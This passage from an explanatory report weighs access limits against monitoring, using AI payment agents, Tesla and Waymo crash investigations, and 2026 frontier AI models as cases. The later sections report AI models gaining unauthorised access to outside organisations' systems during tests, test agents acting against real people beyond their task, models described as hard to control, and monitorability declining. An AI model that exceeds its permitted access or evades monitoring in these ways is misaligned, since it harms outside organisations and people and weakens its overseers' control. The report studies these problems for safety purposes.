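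Monitoring also depends on limits, because the response to an alarm is often to restrict the system. Dai and colleagues propose deciding these responses in advance. If the system crosses a fixed safety threshold, its range of permitted actions shrinks. If the problem persists, the system returns to a more conservative policy, and if the risk stays high, a person has to authorise its actions. Their framework is conceptual, so it does not show how well this would work in practice. They also report evidence for hard limits from simulations in which AI agents ran a supply chain. The gains depended less on the agents' free reasoning than on design choices such as budget caps, which can stop panic ordering.

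Limits on connections can also give a monitor more time. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend "loose coupling", in which the parts of a system do not depend tightly on one another, because failures then spread more slowly and people have longer to adjust. For example, if a bank holds an agent's payments until the next morning, the staff who check alerts have hours instead of seconds, so they are more likely to respond in time even if the detector is no better.

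### Use that moves elsewhere

When one provider restricts its AI system, some users may switch to a less careful provider. Economists have studied a similar effect in transport. According to an analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, stricter air safety rules raise the price of flying, which leads more people to travel by road. The journalist Sid Perkins reported in *Science News* that driving the length of an average non-stop US flight was about 65 times as likely to kill someone as flying it, even counting the airline deaths in the attacks of 11 September 2001. On those figures, a rule that made flying perfectly safe would still cause more deaths than it prevented if it raised fares so much that more than one passenger in 65 drove instead.

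Payments could work the same way. Suppose a provider stops its agent from making them, and a tenth of its customers' payments move to a rival whose agent makes five times as many errors. The rival's agent would make 2.5 errors a month on those 500 payments, costing $250,000. That is half the original payment loss, even if employees make the remaining payments without error. Monitoring would have reduced the loss to $140,000. If a fifth of the payments moved to the rival, the limit would not reduce the loss at all.

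This objection is strongest when one provider limits deployment alone. It is weaker when a regulator imposes the same limit on every provider, or when a company restricts an agent within its own systems, although employees might still turn to unapproved tools. Monitoring can also drive users away if they dislike being watched or keep triggering false alarms. The air travel figures show that displacement can outweigh a safety gain, but they give little idea of how many AI users would switch or how much worse the alternative would be, because flying is unusually safe and driving is its obvious substitute.

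Even without a rival, people who cannot use an AI system will do the task some other way. The North Carolina Department of Labor's *What is meant by hierarchy of controls?* warns employers who replace a dangerous chemical to make sure the new one does not bring its own hazards. A hospital that closes its AI advice line should likewise consider the hazards of what patients may do instead, such as calling a nurse or searching the web.

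### Operating experience

A company that never lets its agent make payments will not learn how well the agent would make them. According to the Department of Defense's standard, some of this knowledge will come only once a system is in service, when accident reports and users' feedback may reveal new hazards or show that a known risk is higher or lower than people thought. A cautious limit could therefore last for years because nobody has the evidence to lift it.

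The company can get some of that evidence without exposing its money. It could have the agent draft payments while employees still make the real ones, then compare the drafts with the payments. Employees and a monitored agent would leave the company equally exposed if the agent made a serious error in one payment in 3,900. To be 95% confident that the agent's rate is lower than that, the company would need about 11,700 drafts in a row without a serious error, which would take a little over two months at 5,000 payments a month. The agent in the example, which makes one error per 1,000 payments, would almost certainly fail this test.

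Reviewing drafts may miss problems that would appear in real use. The employees might overlook the same errors as the agent, and fraudsters have little reason to attack a system that cannot pay them. The company could raise the agent's limit in stages, starting with payments it can afford to lose. Dai and colleagues suggest expanding an agent's autonomy only when the company has a measurable sign of trouble to watch for, a planned response and a named person to take charge. The company would then use monitoring to decide when to raise the limit, while the current limit keeps mistakes affordable.

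How far people should risk errors to gain experience depends on whether they can recover from those errors. A company can learn from a few $1,000 mistakes and correct its records afterwards. But Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that people cannot tolerate even one catastrophe that permanently ends humanity's prospects. People would have no later deployment in which to apply what they learned from it.

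## What happened when both were tried with automated driving?

Carmakers have tried both measures, but nobody has tested one without the other. Tesla let drivers use its Autopilot system on almost any road and relied on monitoring to keep them attentive. US regulators found the monitoring too weak and identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which driver misuse apparently played a role. Waymo's driverless taxis operate only in areas the company has mapped, and they have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same places. But the two companies' cars differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't show how much of Waymo's safety comes from the limits.

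### The Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit the side of a truck that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was travelling at 74 mph, and neither Autopilot nor the driver braked. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, on a scale from 0 to 5.

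The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, blamed the truck driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for relying too much on the automation. It also found two faults in Autopilot's design. First, the system could not reliably recognise crossing traffic, and Tesla told owners in the manual to use it only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them turn it on elsewhere. Second, Tesla judged whether drivers were paying attention by the force of their hands on the steering wheel, which reveals little about where they are looking. In 37 minutes on Autopilot, the car had detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds. Investigators calculated that the driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the truck and react.

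In September 2017, NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to do two things:

- limit these systems to the conditions their makers designed them for;
- sense more effectively whether drivers are engaged, and alert them when they are not.

A restriction by road type would have made Autopilot unavailable at the crash site, no matter how inattentive the driver was. Better monitoring could also have helped on motorways, where such a restriction has no effect. The NTSB considered the restriction feasible because cars could already use satellite positioning and map data to identify the type of road they were on.

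Christopher Hart, a board member, added that very few owners read the manual. Even those who did might have misunderstood it, since the road at Williston was arguably a highway.

### Tesla's response

Tesla had already changed Autopilot's software in September 2016. On a divided or limited-access road, the first warning now came after three minutes without hands on the wheel, enough time for a car at 70 mph to travel 3.5 miles. If the driver ignored that warning and two louder ones, the car slowed down and disabled Autopilot until the driver next started the car. Three warnings in one trip also disabled Autopilot for the rest of it. These penalties limited Autopilot's use, but only after monitoring had found a problem. A UN regulation adopted at about the same time was stricter, requiring a first warning after 15 seconds and deactivation after a minute.

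The road type now affected how soon the warnings came, but drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. In 2020, after a similar fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida, NTSB reported Tesla's argument that limits on where a system can be used do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where to use it. The argument has some merit, since a driver can notice roadworks or a flooded lane that is missing from the map. But it depends on drivers understanding what the system cannot do, and NTSB had concluded that the driver at Williston did not. In its report on another Tesla crash, NTSB again listed driver monitoring and the design domain, the conditions a system is meant for, among the safety issues.

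The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can seek recalls, was initially less critical. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) found no defect in the design of Tesla's crash-avoidance systems and closed the agency's inquiry into the Williston crash after less than seven months.

### The crashes behind the 2023 recall

NHTSA began a second investigation in August 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot hit vehicles at emergency scenes. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing report, covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. Investigators set aside 489, for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault. The other 467 fell into three groups.

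| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | None recorded |
| The driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 | None recorded |

The 13 fatal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a supplement to the report, states that in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. Across 135 incidents, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

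Drivers had these crashes even though they met Tesla's criteria for being engaged. In the monitoring formula's terms, Tesla's monitoring had high coverage, because it checked everyone who used Autopilot, but poor recall, because it counted distracted people as attentive. One of the fatal crashes, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, closely resembled the Williston crash. A Tesla at highway speed hit the side of a truck that was turning across a rural road with cross traffic.

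It is hard to tell how many of the 467 crashes a limit on Autopilot's use would have prevented. NHTSA's tables do not separate frontal crashes on motorways from those on roads with junctions. Tesla had advised against using Autopilot in slippery conditions, and a limit enforcing that advice might have prevented many of the 145 crashes in which cars lost their grip. But the car would have had to detect that the road was slippery, which is harder than looking up its position on a map. A driver steering without Autopilot might also have crashed on the wet road.

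NHTSA compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers with a system that did so much of the driving. Autopilot also discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving, because adjusting the steering by hand switched off the automatic steering. The other systems NHTSA tested paused when the driver steered and then resumed by themselves.

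### The recall and whether it worked

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 of its US cars with Autopilot for a software update that made the warnings more prominent. According to Teslarati, a website that covers Tesla, the update also added checks when drivers turned on automatic steering, used it away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would temporarily lose the feature. Tesla therefore dealt with use on unsuitable roads mainly by monitoring drivers more closely there, although the NTSB had recommended restricting the system.

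NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another the same day into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars and mentions concerns from the agency's preliminary tests. One part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it.

Twenty crashes in the four and a half months after the recall works out to between four and five a month. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same kinds, or 18 a month. The remedy may have helped, but the 20 were only a first count, and the figures are not adjusted for how much people used Autopilot in each period.

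According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, now have the update. This shows that Tesla delivered the remedy, but not that the remedy keeps drivers attentive. The public record does not make clear whether NHTSA has reached a conclusion about that.

### Later inquiries into Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can also drive on city streets, but the driver still has to supervise it. NHTSA has opened two large inquiries into it:

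- **Poor visibility.** NHTSA began examining crashes in glare, fog and dust in October 2024. In March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which now covers 3.2 million cars. NHTSA must complete this step before it can seek a recall, as Chakraborty (2026), in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, explains. The inquiry was still active in July 2026, when the agency sent Tesla a long list of further questions.
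- **Traffic violations.** NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened an inquiry into about 2.9 million cars over breaches of traffic law, such as driving through red lights. In January 2026, Tesla told the agency that it had 8,313 records left to check by hand, and NHTSA (2026) extended its deadline to 23 February. The inquiry was still running in March, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

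Tesla has also started running driverless taxis. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes a commercial service that launched in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 with a small number of cars that have no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla plans to add cars and places gradually. With no driver to monitor, it has begun with the kind of limit that Waymo uses. The limit does not remove every hazard within Austin. In October, NHTSA began assessing a petition, summarised in its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which alleges that Tesla's taxis drive too fast near schools.

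### How a car detects that it is leaving its design domain

To stay within its limits, a car has to detect when conditions are moving outside its design domain, then either hand over to an attentive driver or bring itself to a safe stop. Engineers call this safe state a minimal risk condition, and a car without a driver has to reach it on its own.

Location is easy to check against a map, so a robotaxi can refuse any route that leaves the permitted area. Visibility is much harder to check, especially for a car that relies on cameras, because glare that hides a vehicle ahead may also keep the car from detecting that its cameras are working badly.

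NHTSA suspects that something like this happened with FSD. Tesla moved from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021 and added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the software either failed to detect common conditions such as glare or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also found other crashes in similar conditions in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that an update it began developing in June 2024 might have affected three of the nine crashes.

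Timing matters as much as detection. In its July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first comes into view, how much longer it takes to alert the driver, and how soon after the alert it disengages. At 70 mph, a car travels about 31 metres during each second of delay. A driver who has been looking elsewhere also needs time to understand what is happening.

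Hart objected to systems that stop the car in its lane when the driver doesn't respond, because other vehicles may run into it on a fast road. Hart suggested that if automation has no "graceful exit" when something goes wrong, it might be better to avoid the situation altogether.

But pulling off the road can be worse. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. According to an engineering review by the consultancy Exponent, which Cruise published in January 2024, the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and its software responded to side impacts by moving out of traffic. The car should have stayed where it was, but that response depended on detecting correctly what had happened.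 The crash happened within the area where Cruise had permission to operate, so the geographical limit did not prevent it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

Robotaxis can also stop too readily. When a power cut disabled many of San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, some of Waymo's cars asked remote staff to confirm what to do at dark junctions. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars waiting for an answer held up traffic, and Waymo suspended its service. As with reviewers of AI agents' actions, a fallback that relies on people can fail when many cases need attention at once.

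### Waymo's crash record

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, published the most detailed peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025). They studied the company's driverless trips in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025, using Waymo's mileage figures and the crash reports it must file with NHTSA. Their human benchmark was police-reported crashes of similar vehicles on the same types of road in the same places.

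| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse | 85% lower |
| Crashes that injured pedestrians | 92% lower |
| Crashes that injured cyclists | 82% lower |
| Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions | 96% lower |

The 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from 87% to 99%, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Serious injuries are rarer, so the estimate for them is less certain. The distance studied is too short to show how Waymo compares on deaths. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one death over that distance.

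Insurance claims support the same conclusion. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found two bodily injury claims in 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Both studies involved Waymo researchers, but the crash reports are public, so outsiders can check much of the work.

These results show that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in the areas where they operate, but not that the limits made the cars safer. The benchmark comes from the same streets, which removes most of any advantage Waymo gains from choosing easier places to drive. Measuring the effect of the limits would require data on how the same cars perform elsewhere, such as on icy mountain roads, but Waymo's cars have no record in the places it excludes.

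### Failures inside Waymo's permitted areas

Restricting a car to a mapped area cannot keep it away from hazards that move within that area. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and both cars wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. Waymo recalled its software a few weeks later. The second crash shows that if one car in a fleet mishandles a situation, others running the same software probably will too. In May 2025, Waymo announced another recall after its cars had hit gates, chains and similar barriers.

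School buses have been a more persistent problem. In the United States, drivers must generally stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. Some of Waymo's cars slowed or stopped and then drove past. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 and said it had finished updating every affected car the month before. But most of the incidents NHTSA has recorded happened after that, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). On 9 November 2026, the agency opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, as it had done with Autopilot.

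*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. NHTSA's inquiry covers nearly three quarters of Waymo's own cars. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, so later changes may have worked better than the original remedy.

In November 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo for a tighter limit, under which it would stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it had fixed the problem. This would have lowered children's exposure whatever was wrong with the software, but those areas would have lost a few hours of service a day. The software update lowered the hazard instead of the exposure, so it protected children only to the extent that it worked.

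### Why the comparison cannot isolate the effect of limits

Tesla and Waymo made different choices about limits, but that is only one of the differences between them.

| | Tesla's Autopilot | Waymo's robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Who responds when the system cannot cope | The driver | The car, with advice from remote staff |
| Sensors | Cameras, with radar in older cars | Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers |
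| Where it can operate | Any road with adequate lane markings | Mapped areas, mainly on city streets in the 2025 study |
| Who looks after the car | Mostly private owners | Waymo and its partners |

Any of these differences could affect safety. A robotaxi's sensors may detect a truck that a camera misses, and a driverless car has no driver who might stop paying attention. Limiting where Autopilot could operate would not have changed its sensors or its reliance on a driver. The type of road also matters, because motorways have fewer junctions and pedestrians but more severe collisions.

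The crash records are not comparable either. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received automatic data only from crashes in which airbags or similar devices went off, and airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to the police. Tesla's published crash rates generally count only those more severe crashes. A letter from Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, describes Tesla's safety statistics for FSD as misleading and incomplete. NHTSA based its finding against Autopilot mainly on how individual crashes happened and whether an attentive driver could have avoided them, not on a simple comparison of crash rates.

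A fairer test would compare the same car with and without the limit. Tesla could block Autopilot on roads with cross traffic for a random half of its cars, then compare crashes per mile between the two groups, including the miles people drove themselves. It could do this through software updates, which it already uses to change Autopilot's behaviour. Regulators would need reliable mileage figures to check the result. The NTSB recommended in 2017 that carmakers report how far people drive with automation switched on, and in July 2026 NHTSA was asking Tesla for those figures by letter.

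## What have access limits and monitoring achieved with frontier AI models?

Access limits kept several of 2026's most capable AI models away from most outsiders and gave some organisations a head start on repairing their software. But nobody has published figures on how much misuse the limits prevented, and they did nothing to protect developers from their own models. Monitoring has no clearer record of success. Outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July 2026, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage. British government researchers have since found that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

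### Anthropic's Mythos models

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had remained for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

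Anthropic offered the model to organisations that could use it to repair software. These included eleven launch partners, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

This kind of limit lowers two terms in the risk equation. Would-be attackers can't use the model, which makes attacks less likely. Defenders can use it first to repair their software, which makes the software less vulnerable. The number of people who depend on that software stays the same, so the limit does not change their exposure to an attacker who has another model.

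On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The next two versions, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, also went only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

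Anthropic relaxed the limits by admitting more organisations, but it did not open the models to everyone. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Those who qualify also face weaker automatic blocks than ordinary users do.

### Restrictions by the US government and Google

In June 2026, the US government began deciding who could use some new models. Anthropic had just unveiled Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and presented Fable 5 as a safer version of Mythos. Within days, the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both offline to comply. Officials feared that malicious hackers could use such models against critical computer networks, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

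The administration partly lifted the ban two weeks later, on 26 June, letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 was still unavailable that day, although it was less powerful.

Also on 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that its risk stayed below the limit OpenAI had set for itself. The company still allowed for dangers it had not anticipated, particularly when people used the model together with other tools. OpenAI expected to widen access within weeks and did not want this kind of government approval to become the long-term default.

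On 21 July, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which finds and repairs security flaws, and initially reserved it for governments and trusted partners, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). On 30 September, it withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public "for now". Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes this as a limited release.

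Google also runs a programme called Fairwind, which gives selected defenders access to advanced Gemini models. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the conditions. Google checks each applicant's background and forbids partners to share or resell access. Partners may let only their own security teams use the models, and must track what those employees do. Google uses this monitoring to help enforce its limits after it has granted access.

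### Did the limits reduce misuse?

The published figures are counts of software flaws found, not of attacks prevented. By 2 June, about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, an average of roughly 200 each in eight weeks. A flaw stays open until someone fixes it, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and patching the flaws had become the bottleneck.

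To measure how much misuse the limits prevented, researchers would need to know how many attacks people would have made with a public version of Mythos. They could learn little from a quiet few months, because criminals might have wanted Mythos and failed to get it, used another model, or had no interest in using AI.

The best-supported benefit is extra time for defenders. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. If maintainers fixed 1,000 of the 10,000 flaws each month and nobody found more, a six-month head start would leave 4,000 flaws open, while ten months would leave none. But the partners keep finding flaws, so the value of the head start depends on whether maintainers can fix the most dangerous ones before attackers have a comparable model.

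The evidence for the government's restrictions is weaker. The complete ban on Mythos 5 lasted two weeks, which is too short to show an effect on cybercrime. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University who also works for an AI security company, said that almost nobody in the industry believed there was a factual basis for the action that shut down Fable 5. The administration was responding to a real capability, since Anthropic had warned about what Mythos could do, but that warning supports limiting Mythos more than it supports limiting Fable.

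### What the limits cost

Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced security tools. By June, it had offered Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations, which is about one in a thousand even if only 200,000 need such tools.

The ratio overstates the shortage, because a repair to a common operating system protects everyone who installs it. Organizations without access to Mythos can also use Claude Security, which scans code with Anthropic's best public models. But a partner's repairs to a web browser don't fix booking software that a hospital wrote for itself, and the public models may miss flaws in it that Mythos would find. The hospital would be in the worst position if an attacker obtained a comparable model first.

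Whoever limits access also chooses who benefits. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Google offers the Fairwind models to Google Cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. Google has a commercial reason to favour its own customers, and it published no selection criteria when it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. Anthropic's first partners were mostly large companies. That makes sense because so many people use their software, but it also gave those companies early use of a model that smaller rivals could not get. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might be the ideal place for such work in the medium term.

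Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, objected that the administration was deciding company by company who could use the newest models. "No law. No process. No oversight," Trahan said. A government can consider dangers to people who are not a company's customers, but companies and the public need to know its rules to challenge a decision.

The developer loses sales too. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed the delay to Mythos among the company's costly decisions for safety. Amodei has an interest in presenting the company as willing to make sacrifices, but limiting access certainly reduces sales, because Anthropic cannot sell a model to customers it excludes.

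Less use also means less evidence about how a model behaves. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based some of its confidence in Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model that Anthropic had released, on weeks of public use without a major incident. A developer that keeps a model from the public cannot offer reviewers that evidence. A company that never lets an agent make payments has the same problem, but with a withheld model, the missing evidence would have come from millions of people using it in ways its developer did not plan.

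### Exposure inside the developer

Developers usually keep using the models they withhold from the public. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed two unreleased successors to Mythos 5, called Model 1 and Model 2. Staff "heavily used" Model 2, the more capable one, to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

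Whether keeping a model internal lowers exposure therefore depends on the danger.

| Danger | Effect of keeping the model internal |
|---|---|
| A criminal uses the model to attack someone | The criminal would need a stolen copy or help from an insider |
| The model does damage in a customer's systems | The customer is no longer exposed |
| The model does damage in the developer's systems | None |
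| The model reaches someone else's systems during a test | None |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, as less likely to come from external use than from internal use. Limiting access can prevent at most the harm from the uses it excludes. If outside customers accounted for 20% of the expected harm from misalignment, withholding the model from all of them would still leave 80%. Outside users probably account for close to 100% of the harm from criminal misuse, so limiting release is a much better response to that risk.

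Internal use may also expose people outside the company to hazards. For example, if Model 2 writes faulty software or training data, the fault could end up in a product that Anthropic later releases. A model with internet access can also reach other people's computers even if no customers use it.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed their most powerful models would be safe to release, and the sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some people suggested using future frontier models only internally, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

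Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use. The company also said it might slow down or hold back, even to its own disadvantage. It had already delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security. Delaying training postpones exposure for staff as well as customers, whereas limiting release postpones it only for customers. Mills's sources were anonymous and had no access to a common set of tests, so their accounts are better evidence of how worried some insiders were than of how dangerous the models are.

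Incidents in 2026 give the concern some support. In July, during internal testing, OpenAI models reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to have no internet connection but had one by mistake. As is standard for such tests, the models ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, so in that respect outsiders were less protected from them than from released models.

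Anthropic's critics want firmer rules for how the company uses its own models. Nathan Calvin objected that one of its safety frameworks had no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei replied by defending the framework, saying the company needed flexibility. A company may well need to adapt its controls when its models change every few months, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept to a rule it is free to change.

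### What reviewers concluded about monitoring

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "very low" in February 2026 and raised this to "low" in August, after its models' cybersecurity incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August rating on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk in July had been low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards and training.

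Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the report's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The published review criticises the company, so there is little reason to think that this power made it more favourable. The narrow evidence is a bigger limitation, because the reviewers could not check for themselves how well the monitoring worked.

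In terms of the risk equation, the reviewers were reassured more by a small hazard than by low exposure. That reassurance will not last if models keep improving. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, reached a related conclusion about the danger that AI could speed up AI research too much for people to manage. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

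Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, tests frontier models before their developers deploy them. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, concludes that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected in May.

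These findings do not mean that monitoring has stopped working, and the institute still treats it as central to AI safety. But the trend makes a monitor's past performance a poorer guide to how it will do with the next model. If recall in the earlier example fell from 90% to 60% with newer models, the monitor would avert 48% of the harm instead of 72%. A company that had rightly chosen monitoring over a limit that averts 60% of the harm would then do better with the limit.

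There is no agreed way to turn such findings into an overall level of risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. Outside evaluators therefore have few clear claims to audit, which makes it harder to trust either a company's reassurances or a critic's warnings. Publishing more of the underlying evidence would help address this.

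### Searching for incidents after the event

Monitoring can involve searching a very large number of transcripts, as Anthropic's search for its four incidents shows. The company found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work. It didn't identify the fourth, which dated from January, until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million for closer examination. Claude reviewed those and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

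People would have needed about 1.5 million hours to read the 9.2 million transcripts at ten minutes each, so an automatic reviewer was the only practical choice. But the reviewer was Claude, checking the work of other Claude models. Dai and colleagues' warning about letting AI check AI applies here, since related models may share blind spots. The search let Anthropic notify the affected organisations and look for causes, but it came after the intrusion, so it could lower only the future exposure of others.

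In August, the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its security tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. It paused its riskiest security tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how the institute then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them. After these changes, it was able to resume most of its evaluation work by 1 October.

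The institute thus chose both a tighter limit and better monitoring. Verma (2026) gives a reason for combining them in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*: "we can't contain or control what we can't see". A computer with no network connection contains an agent whether or not anyone is watching, so the claim is too strong if taken literally, but someone still has to check that the connection is missing. Anthropic believed that its test models had no internet access, and checking the connection would have been simpler than judging what the models were doing with it.

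### Do safeguards lead to wider deployment?

Developers treat safeguards as a condition of release, so better monitoring can lead them to deploy a model more widely. In April, Anthropic said it wanted to offer models as capable as Mythos to ordinary users eventually, but first needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on a less risky Opus model. In June, it said it did not have strong enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that did. OpenAI combined stronger safeguards with a phased release for GPT-5.6 Sol, and by November it had adopted further safety requirements that could slow its releases.

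The effect on total harm depends on how much use grows and how much misuse the safeguards miss. If everyone with access is equally likely to misuse the model, the relationship is simple:

**Change in harm = growth in use × share of misuse that gets through**

If use grows tenfold and the safeguards block 90% of misuse, the harm stays the same. If Anthropic went from 200 organisations to 200,000, the safeguards would have to block 99.9% of misuse, or three nines of reliability in Hendrycks and Mazeika's terms, to keep the harm from rising. Even that would probably not be enough, because organisations that Anthropic had not vetted would be more likely than its first partners to misuse the model.

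Safeguards have improved, but probably not by very much. In December 2025, the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers could still bypass every system they tested in some way. Hours of expert effort would deter many casual users, though perhaps not a determined criminal group.

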